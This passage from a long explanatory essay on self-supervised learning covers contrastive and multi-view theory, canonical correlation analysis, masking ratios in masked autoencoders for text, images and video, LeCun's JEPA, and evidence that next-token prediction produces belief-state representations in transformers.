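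Contrastive training supplies what the detour needs. A model that perfectly distinguishes genuine pairs from random ones has learned the ratio

g(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) p(x₂))

which is how many times more often the two views occur together than they would by chance. Tosh and colleagues pick m random examples of the second view, z₁ to z_m, and represent x₁ by its m ratios to them. The detour is then approximately a weighted sum of these numbers:

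μ(x₁) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ g(x₁, zᵢ) E[Y|X₂ = zᵢ]

A linear classifier can learn the weights from m labelled examples, with extra error proportional to 1/m. This explains why a simple classifier can work well on top of a complicated network.

In the two-bit example, both shortfalls are zero for the label s. For the label n₁, written as 0 or 1, ε₁ is 0 but ε₂ is ¼. The detour always predicts ½, so its squared error is ¼, which equals the theorem's limit.

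Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, prove a similar result in bits. If Z keeps everything that X₁ shares with X₂, then

I(Z;Y) ≥ I(X₁;Y) − I(X₁;Y|X₂)

The last term is the information about the label that the first view provides and the second doesn't. Tsai and colleagues also show that Z has to keep I(X₁;X₂|Y), the information the views share that is unrelated to the label. For example, two crops of a dog photo might both show that the sun was low, and training on agreement between them doesn't push the model to discard that information.

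A related theorem covers models that predict one part of the data from another. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, assume that the two parts are independent once the label is known. They give the example of sorting pictures into deserts, forests and seas after training a model to predict the background colour. If the type of scene is the only link between the rest of the picture and its colour, the best prediction is

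E[X₂|X₁ = x₁] = Σ_y P(Y = y|x₁) E[X₂|Y = y]

The model can make this prediction only by working out how probable each type of scene is. As long as the average colours of the types are different enough, a linear classifier can recover those probabilities from the prediction. The number of labelled examples it needs grows with the number of classes but doesn't depend on the size of the pictures. Lee and colleagues admit that strict independence is rare. In a weaker version of the theorem, the parts may also share hidden variables, such as a building's architectural style, and the error grows with any remaining dependence between the parts.

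These theorems assume that the views share the label, so they can't show that a given choice of views does. Maximizing mutual information also doesn't guarantee a useful representation. A network could scramble each photograph reversibly, which would preserve all the shared information but might leave nothing a linear classifier could use. Tosh and colleagues cite such doubts about whether mutual information explains contrastive learning, and give it only a secondary role in their own account.

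### How much the views should share

LeCun's claim that more redundant data teaches more concepts would suggest making the views as similar as possible. Tian and colleagues recommend the opposite. For a known task, the best views share as little as possible while each keeps everything about the label:

minimize I(v₁;v₂), subject to I(v₁;y) = I(v₂;y) = I(x;y)

If the two views share less information than is needed to predict the label, the representation loses some of that information. If they share more, the representation contains irrelevant detail, which can make a classifier generalize worse. Identical views are the extreme case of sharing too much, because training on them does not push the encoder to discard anything.

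To test the rule, Tian and colleagues used pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photograph as views and moved the patches farther apart. As the estimated mutual information between the patches fell, accuracy on two image datasets rose, peaked when the patches were offset by 128 pixels in each direction, and then fell. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose and then fell as cropping and colour shifts became stronger. A new recipe based on these results reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, although it combined several changes.

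The rule is hard to apply without labels, because the information to preserve depends on the task. Tian and colleagues also trained a network to recode the colours of images so that the colour channels, which served as the views, shared less. With one colour system, this lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%, because the network removed too much shared information. When they also trained the network with 5,000 labelled images to show what to preserve, accuracy rose to 87.0%.

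### Canonical correlation analysis

Statisticians were looking for what two sets of measurements share long before neural networks. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace the idea to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. One of his examples was children's scores in reading and arithmetic. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the first set and a weighted sum of the second that correlate as strongly as possible:

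maximize corr(a·x₁, b·x₂) over the weights a and b

CCA then finds the pair of weighted sums with the next highest correlation, among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Barlow Twins also trains its features to be correlated across views and uncorrelated with each other, but it computes them with a deep network instead of weighted sums. In the two-bit example, CCA would recover s from both views with a correlation of 1 and find no other correlated pair.

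If all the measurements follow a joint bell curve, the correlations ρᵢ give the mutual information:

I(X₁;X₂) = −½ Σᵢ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

For two neighbouring pixels, which have only one correlation, this is the formula used earlier for photographs.

CCA finds what the views share even when it is faint. Karakasis and Saad describe two mobile phone masts that both receive a weak signal from a user on the border between them, along with much stronger signals from users closer to each mast. A method that looks for the strongest pattern in either recording would miss the weak signal, but CCA can find it because it appears in both recordings.

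Later versions replaced the weighted sums with more flexible functions, and in 2013 with a neural network for each view. Self-supervised methods then began to make both views from a single input instead of measuring them separately. Karakasis and Saad warn that flexible functions can make views correlate even when they have nothing in common. For instance, a network large enough to memorize its training pairs could achieve a perfect correlation by assigning each pair its own arbitrary code. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that a model has found something the views share.

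Two views can share information without having any exact part in common. Karakasis and Saad discuss a strict measure from 1973 that counts only what can be computed exactly from either view alone. In the two-bit example, this measure is one bit. In the two-symbol chain, neighbouring symbols share 0.531 bits, but the strict measure is zero because neither symbol determines anything about the other with certainty.

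### When only one view has the answer

The redundancy assumption is least safe when the views come from different instruments. A force sensor on a robot's hand registers pressure that a camera can't see, and a patient's blood test may reveal what a questionnaire doesn't. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, divide the information about a label into three parts:

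I(X₁,X₂;Y) = S + U₁ + U₂

S is the information about the label that the views share, U₁ = I(X₁;Y|X₂) is the information about it that only the first view has, and U₂ is the same for the second. They prove that representations that keep only what the views share lose U₁ + U₂. With information in nats, the lowest possible classification error is then at most 1 − exp(S − H(Y)). For the label n₁, S is zero and the bound is 50%, which is the actual error.

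Training also suffers when the views share little. Liang and colleagues give the example of cartoons with figurative captions. The recordings from children's head cameras have the same problem, since most utterances refer to nothing in view.

The proposed remedy, FactorCL, learns separate representations for what the views share and for what is unique to each. To find the unique part, it trains each view's representation to match that of an altered copy of the view, and penalizes information shared with the other view. Its reported results are the best to date on six benchmarks, including tests of sarcasm detection and disease prediction. However, the alterations must change everything except what matters for the task, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether colour matters.

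Other methods keep information that standard alterations would remove. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) trains several embedding spaces in parallel, each sensitive to one type of alteration. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* adds a second task, predicting how the alterations of the two views differ. The model can predict a difference in colour only if its representation contains information about colour.

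This can go too far. When *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) used such representations to search for similar flowers, most methods often returned a different species in the same colours. Its own method found the right species more consistently and was about five percentage points more accurate on the flower dataset than the next best method.

Adding views is another option. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) notes that two-view methods need the relevant information in every pair, whereas many views may contain more of it in total. In the two-bit example, a third view (n₁, n₃) would share n₁ with x₁, so training on that pair would encourage the model to keep n₁.

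## Why do pixels and words need different prediction targets?

Masked prediction needs only an input with part of it hidden, not altered views of that input. It worked well on text several years before it worked well on images, partly because pixels share information with each other differently than words do. This difference is also why LeCun wants models to predict representations instead of pixels.

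### Hidden words and hidden patches

BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, learned by restoring 15% of the tokens in each passage. Its designers reasoned that hiding more would leave too little context, and hiding less would make training inefficient.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to photographs. Its masked autoencoder (MAE) divides a photograph into 196 square patches and hides 147 of them (75%) at random. An encoder processes the 49 visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output along with markers for the missing positions and predicts the hidden pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. After training, the researchers keep only the encoder.

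Increasing the share of hidden patches to 75% raised the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's representations of ImageNet photographs from 54.6% to 73.5%. The share mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned the encoder, training all of it further with labels. Any share between 40% and 80% then worked well.

Kaiming He and colleagues explain the high masking ratio by the redundancy of images. If one patch of a blue sky is missing, a model can continue the blue from the patches around it without knowing what a sky is. To fill the gap in "she took an umbrella because the forecast promised ___", a model needs to connect umbrellas with weather. Some missing words are as easy to predict as the patch of sky, such as the one in "___ Kong", but masking a few words per sentence is usually enough to make a language model use the meaning of the passage. Getting the same effect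 with a photograph requires masking most of its patches.

The arrangement of the hidden patches matters too. When He and colleagues kept one patch in four visible in a regular grid, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.0%, probably because every hidden patch had a visible one beside it. Hiding the same share in large blocks lowered accuracy to 63.9%, perhaps because too few visible patches remained nearby to constrain the prediction.

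Making the prediction task harder doesn't help if the data has no further structure to learn. In the two-symbol chain, a hidden symbol has 0.258 bits of uncertainty when both its neighbours are visible. If only every fourth symbol is visible, the middle one of three hidden symbols has 0.485 bits, but the model still has to learn only the probability of 0.9. A photograph has further structure because its distant parts depend on each other through objects and scenes, but learning these dependencies improves a model's predictions little when it can predict hidden pixels from visible neighbours.

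### Why more masking helps some language models

BERT's 15% masking rate was not the best choice for every model. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that, with a short training schedule, the best rate was 40% for a model with 354 million parameters, 20% for one with 124 million, and 15% for one with 51 million. With longer training, the largest model did about equally well at 15% and 40%.

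They also hid 80% of the tokens, which made the text almost impossible to restore. For each missing token, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 1,141 equally likely tokens, compared with about 18 when 15% were hidden. The model still learned a good deal from this text. After fine-tuning, it scored 80.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 84.2% for the model trained with 15% hidden and 61.5% for a network without pre-training.

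Masking more of a text removes context, but it also gives the model more tokens to predict in each passage. Wettig and colleagues tested these effects separately. Their baseline model, which hid and predicted 40% of the tokens, scored 84.5% on the same test. When they hid only 5% at a time but still had the model predict 40% in total, the score rose to 86.9%. When they hid 40% but had the model predict only half of those tokens, it fell to 83.7%. The larger model therefore benefited from the extra predictions despite the lost context. In photographs, removing context is itself useful because it makes the hidden parts harder to guess.

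### Hiding nine tenths of a video

Video makes copying even easier, since most of a frame also appears in the frames before and after it. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) extended the MAE to 16-frame clips. They cut each clip into 1,568 blocks (196 positions at each of eight points in time) and hid blocks at random. Hiding 90% of the blocks worked best, and 95% was nearly as good. Hiding 75% or 50% worked less well, even though the encoder saw more of the clip.

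A clip in which nothing moves shows why. A position stays completely hidden only if all eight of its blocks are hidden, so the share of the picture that the model can see somewhere in the clip is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Hiding 90% of this clip is therefore like hiding only 43% of a photograph. Hiding 75% of the blocks would leave 90% of the picture visible, and hiding 50% would leave nearly all of it visible. Real clips contain motion, but usually not much from one frame to the next.

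*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses tube masking, which hides the same positions in every frame, so the model can't copy a motionless object in a hidden position from another frame. It also trains on only every second or fourth frame, because successive frames are so alike that they show little motion. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of actions that differ mainly in their motion, hiding 90% of each clip gave 69.6% accuracy with tube masking and 68.3% with random masking.

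Researchers don't agree that tubes are better. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) also reports an improvement of about 1% from tubes, but Feichtenhofer and colleagues found random masking better by 0.9 points on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips showing human actions. Both 2022 groups found that hiding whole frames was much worse, with accuracy falling to 61.5% in Tong and colleagues' test. Feichtenhofer and colleagues compare filling in whole frames to predicting future or past frames and suggest that it may be too difficult, which fits LeCun's long struggle with video prediction.

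| Data | Share hidden in the best result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 51 million parameters | 15% | Wettig and colleagues |
| Text, 354 million parameters | 40% | Wettig and colleagues |
| Photographs | 75% | He and colleagues |
| Video, random blocks | 90% | Feichtenhofer and colleagues |
| Video, tubes | 90% | Tong and colleagues |

The best masking ratio reflects how easily a model can guess the broad appearance of a hidden part. The ratio rises from text to images to video, which Feichtenhofer and colleagues take as support for the idea that it reflects redundancy. But Chinchilla compressed text far better than photographs, which would make text more redundant. The measurements differ because a compressor has to encode the exact value of every pixel, including the camera's noise, while an MAE gets a low loss for a smooth patch of roughly the right colour. The best ratio also depends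 on the model. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, it nearly tripled with model size on the same kind of text.

### Which level of structure the mask selects

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, offer a theory of what a model learns from a given mask. They assume that a hierarchy of hidden variables generates each picture. In a picture of a dog, the top variable might represent the dog. It determines variables for the head and body, which determine others for the ears and fur. The lowest variables produce the pixels.

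Kong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an MAE recovers the smallest set of variables that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts of an image share for any given mask. If the mask covers only half an ear, the two parts share the colour and texture of that ear, so the model can restore the missing half without representing a dog. If it covers the whole head, the visible body and the hidden head are related mainly through the kind of animal, so the model has to represent that. But if only a scrap of ear remains visible, the shared information again includes the ear's texture. The theory therefore predicts that both very low and very high masking ratios lead to low-level representations.

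The proof requires that no information is lost from one level to the next, which is a strong assumption for photographs because one object often hides another. Kong and colleagues also tested the prediction by training MAEs at five masking ratios. In the table, shape bias measures how much a model relies on shape rather than texture to classify images, and the detection score measures how well it locates objects after fine-tuning.

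| Share hidden | Linear classifier, ImageNet | Shape bias | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 0.14 | 30.5 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 0.25 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 0.25 | 34.9 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 0.26 | 39.7 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 0.20 | 37.2 |

The results get worse when 90% of the image is hidden, as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues also describe the representations at 90% as similar to those at 10%, but their results hardly support this. The model trained at 90% beat the one trained at 50% at both classification and detection, and its shape bias was closer to the best value than to the lowest. Hiding too little of a photograph seems to harm the representations much more than hiding too much.

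### What squared error rewards

Masking changes which information helps to restore an image, but the loss still measures pixel error. Suppose that two independent numbers describe each picture: the lighting, with a variance of 100, and the class of object, with a variance of 1. If the encoder can pass only one number to the decoder, the average squared error is 1 when it keeps the lighting and 100 when it keeps the class. The best code for restoring pictures therefore keeps the lighting and accounts for 99% of the variance, but a classifier that uses this code can only guess the object.

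A code of two numbers could keep both the lighting and the class, but the model would still learn them at different speeds. In a simple linear model trained in small steps, the error on each feature shrinks at a rate proportional to the feature's variance, so the model would need about 100 times as many steps to learn the class as to learn the lighting.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether real images have this problem. They ranked patterns of variation across images by the share of pixel variance each explains, then trained a supervised classifier on small ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the top or bottom patterns. Its accuracy was 45% with the top patterns, which explain 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom patterns, which explain only 20%. Autoencoders learned the top patterns first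 and the bottom ones far more slowly, which may be why an MAE's representations are still improving after 1,600 passes over ImageNet.

The mismatch was small for pictures without backgrounds and grew with finer categories and more realistic images. The mismatch also depends on the task. Variation in lighting makes objects harder to name, but a model judging the time of day would need that information.

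We therefore can't tell much about what a model has learned from how well it reconstructs images. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, giving one of each pair an extra training signal from the labels. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The details that distinguish the categories account for so little of the pixel variance that learning them barely changes the error.

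A small change to the MAE supports the same conclusion. Kaiming He and colleagues normalized the pixels in each patch using the patch's own mean and standard deviation, so the model no longer had to predict overall brightness and contrast. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 84.9% to 85.4%. In Feichtenhofer and colleagues' study, the same change raised accuracy on video from 83.8% to 84.4%. Both gains are small, so brightness and contrast can't be the whole problem.

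Kaiming He and colleagues found that the decoder also affects how abstract the encoder's representation is. A linear classifier on the encoder's output reached 65.5% accuracy when the decoder had one layer and 73.5% when it had eight. They attribute the gain to the last layers before the output specializing in producing pixels. In a deeper decoder, more of these layers fall outside the encoder. BERT can use a very simple decoder because it predicts words, which already carry meaning.

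### When restoring the input is the better choice

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exactly which features each objective keeps in a linear model. When the features vary independently, their result reduces to two scores. Let v be a feature's variance and a the variance that the random alterations add to it. A model with limited room keeps the features with the highest scores:

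reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

joint embedding: v / (v + a)

The joint-embedding score is the share of the altered feature's variance that comes from the original picture. The reconstruction score multiplies that share by the feature's variance, which favors high-variance features even when the alterations disturb them.

In the lighting example, suppose the alterations add a variance of 1 to the class, which gives it a score of ½ under both objectives. A joint-embedding model then ranks the class above the lighting if the alterations add a variance of more than 100 to the lighting. A reconstruction model does so only if they add more than 19,900.

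The advantage reverses when the lighting is faint. If its variance is 0.1 and nothing alters it, the lighting scores only 0.1 under reconstruction, so the model keeps the class. Under joint embedding, the lighting scores 1, the highest possible, because it is unaltered, so the model keeps the lighting instead. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which alterations to use, and joint embedding when the irrelevant features are strong or good alterations are available.

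Both methods still need suitable alterations, even with more data. A model trained with labels can eventually learn that lighting is irrelevant, because it sees the same label on images with different lighting. A self-supervised model has no labels, so it may learn from a million more photographs only that lighting varies a lot.

The scores also explain why, as Balestriero and LeCun proved, adding equal random noise to every pixel doesn't change which features a linear autoencoder keeps. Equal noise gives every feature the same a, so the feature with the larger variance still has the higher score. Masking can change the order because it doesn't affect all features equally. Its benefit varied with the dataset, though, and most kinds of masking did harm on simple images of digits.

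Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on 100 ImageNet categories with increasingly severe corruption, such as noise and blur. From the mildest to the most severe level, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for the MAE, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. BYOL used a different type of network from the other two, so the comparison between the MAE and DINO is cleaner.

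### JEPA, step by step

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's JEPA, combines the missing parts of masked prediction with the internal targets of joint embedding. For a video, training starts by hiding a region of the clip. One encoder, E, processes the incomplete clip x, and a second encoder, E′, processes the complete clip y. A predictor, P, then has to infer the second representation from the first:

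loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y)

Training adjusts E and P to reduce this distance but doesn't adjust E′ directly. In one common version, the weights of E′ are a slowly moving average of the weights of E, which is one of several ways to discourage collapse.

In the previous section's example, the two views are (s, n₁) and (s, n₂). A model that has to restore the second view from the first can predict s but not n₂. If n₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model's best guess under squared error is ½, and its average error never falls below ¼. In images, this averaging appears as blur, so a ball that might roll left or right becomes two faint balls. A JEPA predicts a representation of the second view instead, so it can reduce its loss to zero by leaving n₂ out of that representation.

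The encoder could also reduce the loss to zero by leaving out s, which is called collapse. LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) therefore give the full architecture four training aims: maximize the information in each of the two representations, minimize the prediction error, and minimize the information in an extra variable that the predictor can receive. This variable supplies what the visible part doesn't reveal, such as which way a car will turn, and its information should be limited because it could otherwise contain the answer.

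On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example of a self-driving car on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf on the trees beside the road, while a JEPA's encoder can represent the fact that leaves are moving and drop the rest. But the JEPA objective selects for predictable information, which only partly overlaps with useful information. For example, a pedestrian stepping into the road is important but hard to predict, while the objective does not push the encoder to drop a television channel's logo, which is perfectly predictable even if it is useless.

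Designing JEPA takes less knowledge about images than designing methods that match altered versions of a photograph. LeCun points out that DINO depends on crops, blur and other changes designed for pictures, while I-JEPA, the version for still images, only hides blocks of the image. Researchers still have to choose the size and shape of those blocks, which also matter for masked prediction.

In Feichtenhofer and colleagues' study, pre-training by reconstruction raised a large network's accuracy on Kinetics-400 from 71.4% to 84.4%. LeCun therefore overstated the case when he told Fridman that learning image and video representations this way had been "essentially a complete failure". His criticism fits better when the encoder is not fine-tuned. Kaiming He and colleagues' MAE scored 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, 11 points below its score after fine-tuning. In LeCun's slides, DINOv2,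 a later joint-embedding model, scores 86.5% with a linear classifier alone, although the two models differ in more than their objectives.

### Testing models on impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect by comparing how long they look at possible events and at impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave models a similar test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The model predicts the representation of the next frames, and its surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual representations. It passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip than for a matching possible one.

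V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right in one set of clips, IntPhys, and 62% in another, InfLevel. Chance is 50% in both. A model that predicts pixels and several language models that accept video scored closer to chance. Even a V-JEPA trained on one week of video did better than chance.

This is good evidence that V-JEPA's predictions reflect some regularities of the physical world, but weaker evidence that the other models lack them. A pixel predictor's total error comes mostly from fine detail, so it may hardly change when a small object vanishes, even if the model predicted that the object would stay. The language models took a different test, since they had to answer in words. The original clips are also simple. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder set of scenes, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues found that most models performed at chance, while people were almost always right.

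In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used prediction to control robots. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The new predictor learned to predict the next representation from the current one and the robot's movement. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the system compares possible movements and picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the representation of the goal. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although the training data contained no recordings from either laboratory.

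Aw and colleagues' experiments with recordings from children's head cameras suggest that predicting pixels can work well for video. Their model, which predicts pixels, learned more about moving objects from those recordings than V-JEPA 2 did. The mask in their model leaves the first frame whole, so the model has to work out only how things moved. A well-chosen mask can therefore spare a model from predicting some of the detail that JEPA relies on its encoder to discard.

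### Why text can do without this step

LeCun attributes the success of next-token prediction to language being "already to some level abstract". Writers have already left out much of the unpredictable detail, so a language model can predict the words directly. A JEPA's encoder has to learn to leave such detail out.

A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. With the modest camera noise assumed earlier, about 2 bits per value, each frame holds about 300,000 bits that no model can predict. Naming which of 1,000 kinds of object the frame shows takes only about 10 bits. The noise adds the same amount to the loss whatever the model does, so the model can still learn, but those 10 bits are a tiny part of the loss. In text, a single token often names the object.

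LeCun also argues that possible video frames, unlike words, are too many to list. He concludes in his slides that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. The number of frames alone can't justify this conclusion, because possible pages of text are also too many to list. A language model assigns a probability to a page by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, and a model can do the same with pixels, as Chinchilla did when it compressed photographs. Such a model can represent the distribution, but it uses most of its capacity on fine detail. LeCun told Fridman, more carefully, that nobody knows how to represent these distributions "in ways that are useful".

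In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that self-supervised learning from video is "much harder than from text", and that this holds "even in representation space". This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that models learn more concepts from more redundant data. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the difficulty of finding a good objective and the second is about how much a model could learn with one. On this reading, redundancy helps only once the objective stops penalizing the model for details it can't predict.

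The masking experiments suggest that the kind of redundancy also matters. Tong and colleagues skipped frames and hid 90% of the rest because redundancy between neighbours let the model avoid learning anything deeper. V-JEPA predicts representations, but it also hides the same region in every frame, as they did. Both methods remove the strongest correlations so that the model has to use weaker ones between distant parts of the video, which depend on objects and their motion. LeCun's claim is plausible for this long-range redundancy, but it is a small part of the total, so video's greater overall redundancy doesn't show that it teaches more concepts.

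### Evidence for predicting video directly

Several results count against LeCun's advice to abandon generative models. In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (2025), Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues trained transformers on over a trillion visual tokens to predict the next token in videos and images. The representations were competitive on tasks including image recognition, video classification, object tracking and robot control. The loss fell predictably as the models grew, as it does for language models, though at a different rate. These results show that cutting videos into tokens can produce useful representations, although LeCun told Manyika that it "doesn't work that well".

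The tokens already leave out fine detail, but earlier tests suggest that this abstraction isn't enough to explain the result. When Kaiming He and colleagues trained a model to predict tokens of this kind instead of ordinary pixels, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.3% after fine-tuning but fell from 73.5% to 71.6% with a linear classifier. In Feichtenhofer and colleagues' video experiments, tokens did no better than ordinary pixels.

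In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained vision models with up to seven billion parameters on web images without captions. They compared these models with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions, trained on the same images. The models without captions kept improving with size and matched CLIP on a broad set of tests, including questions about pictures. This supports LeCun's view that a model can learn a lot from images alone, but it is little evidence for pixel prediction, because the main models used a joint-embedding method.

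Video generators, which produce every pixel, provide a more direct test. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, simulate tool use and solve simple mazes without specific training for these tasks. Training to generate video can therefore produce abilities well beyond copying textures. But Veo 3 also learned from text describing its training videos, so the experiment can't show how much of its ability came from the pixels.

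Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, removed that uncertainty by training video generators on simulated balls and blocks that obey simple laws of motion. The models predicted motion almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the training range. They failed outside it, and larger models and more data didn't solve the problem. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example, matching first by colour, then by size, speed and shape. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, so a model that had learned the laws would not have used it to predict motion.

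The preference for colour resembles the lighting example, in which the most conspicuous feature has the most influence. But the experiment didn't include a JEPA, so it can't show that predicting representations would have led to the law. V-JEPA's success with impossible events doesn't show this either, since noticing that an object has vanished doesn't require calculating how fast it should move.

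### Predicting representations of text

If text is already abstract, a model should gain little from predicting representations of it. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) tried this kind of prediction in *LLM-JEPA*, using pairs of texts with the same content in different forms, such as an English instruction and the code that carries it out. The model still predicts every next token, but an additional loss trains it to predict the representation of one text from that of the other.

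This combination did better than next-token prediction alone with several families of language models, so predicting words had not fully captured what the two forms share. Next-token prediction remained part of the training, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model could do without it. The method also needs two versions of the same content, and most text exists in only one.

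## Why might predicting the next token produce abstractions?

A language model's loss measures only how well the model predicts tokens. The usual argument that models form abstractions anyway is that some tokens are hard to predict without information about what produced them. In a well-known version from 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to infer what in the world creates them, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who write the text. Sutskever thought such a model could do more than copy people, because it could guess how a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would behave.

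The argument applies to very good predictors. It doesn't say how good a predictor has to be, or whether training will produce one.

### Two coins

Suppose that someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin 1 lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin 2 with probability 0.1. A model sees only the tosses. After two heads, the probability b that the coin is coin 1 is

b = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.988

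and the probability of another head is

0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) ≈ 0.890

| Tosses so far | Probability of coin 1 | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HH | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| HHT | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HHTT | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each head multiplies the odds of coin 1 by nine, and each tail divides them by nine, so b depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up. For example, b is the same after H, HHT, HTH and THH. The data don't include the coin's identity, but the best prediction depends on which coin it probably is. A model that computes its prediction from an internal version of b therefore has an abstraction in the strict sense.

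Tracking the coin also lowers the loss. A model that ignores the past has an average loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that uses only the last toss, and assigns probability 0.82 to the next one matching it, has a loss of 0.680 bits. A model that tracks b gets close to 0.469 bits.

However, a model can make the best possible predictions without identifying the real cause. If a machine with two settings printed the same sequences, the best predictions would be the same, and the model couldn't tell whether a coin or a machine had produced the data. A model can learn about the underlying reality from text only where differences in that reality change what people write.

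### Belief states in a transformer

The coin never changes, but most hidden causes do. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. The best predictor of such a source keeps a belief state, which is a list of the probabilities of all the hidden states. Let η be the current list and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x. After token x, the new belief is

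η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer learns these beliefs when trained only to predict the next token. Its main source, Mess3, has three hidden states, one for each of the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. An observer who starts with no information and sees A and then B should give the three states probabilities of 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. If B comes first, the first two probabilities swap, so order matters here, unlike with the coins.

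Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern whose details repeat at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the tokens and fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from 64 of its activations. The probe's predictions reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the sets of probabilities among the sequences, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the probe alone could not have produced the pattern.

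In Mess3, every belief gives a different prediction for the next token, so the probe may have found only the model's next-token prediction. A test on a source called Random–Random–XOR rules this out. The source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. An observer waiting for the first random bit and one waiting for the second both predict 50/50, but their predictions for later tokens differ. Many of the source's 36 belief states share a next-token prediction in this way.

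Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the transformer's activations. These closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore kept information that made no difference to the next token. Keeping it is useful because it will affect the prediction of some later token. The probe could find these beliefs only from all the layers together.

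The 2024 study didn't change the beliefs inside the model to test whether the model uses them. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts Random–Random–XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The study's data sources had at most five hidden states. For natural language, a full list of hidden-state probabilities would be longer than the model's list of activations, so a model would have to compress it.

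### Larger and more natural tests

A model can compress its beliefs by tracking unrelated causes separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each token, drawn from a set of 432, combined the outputs of five hidden three-state processes. Representing a belief about every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but representing a separate belief about each process takes only ten in total. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. A wider model with room for all 242 gave similar results. Even when the processes were linked, so that separate beliefs lost some information, the models learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

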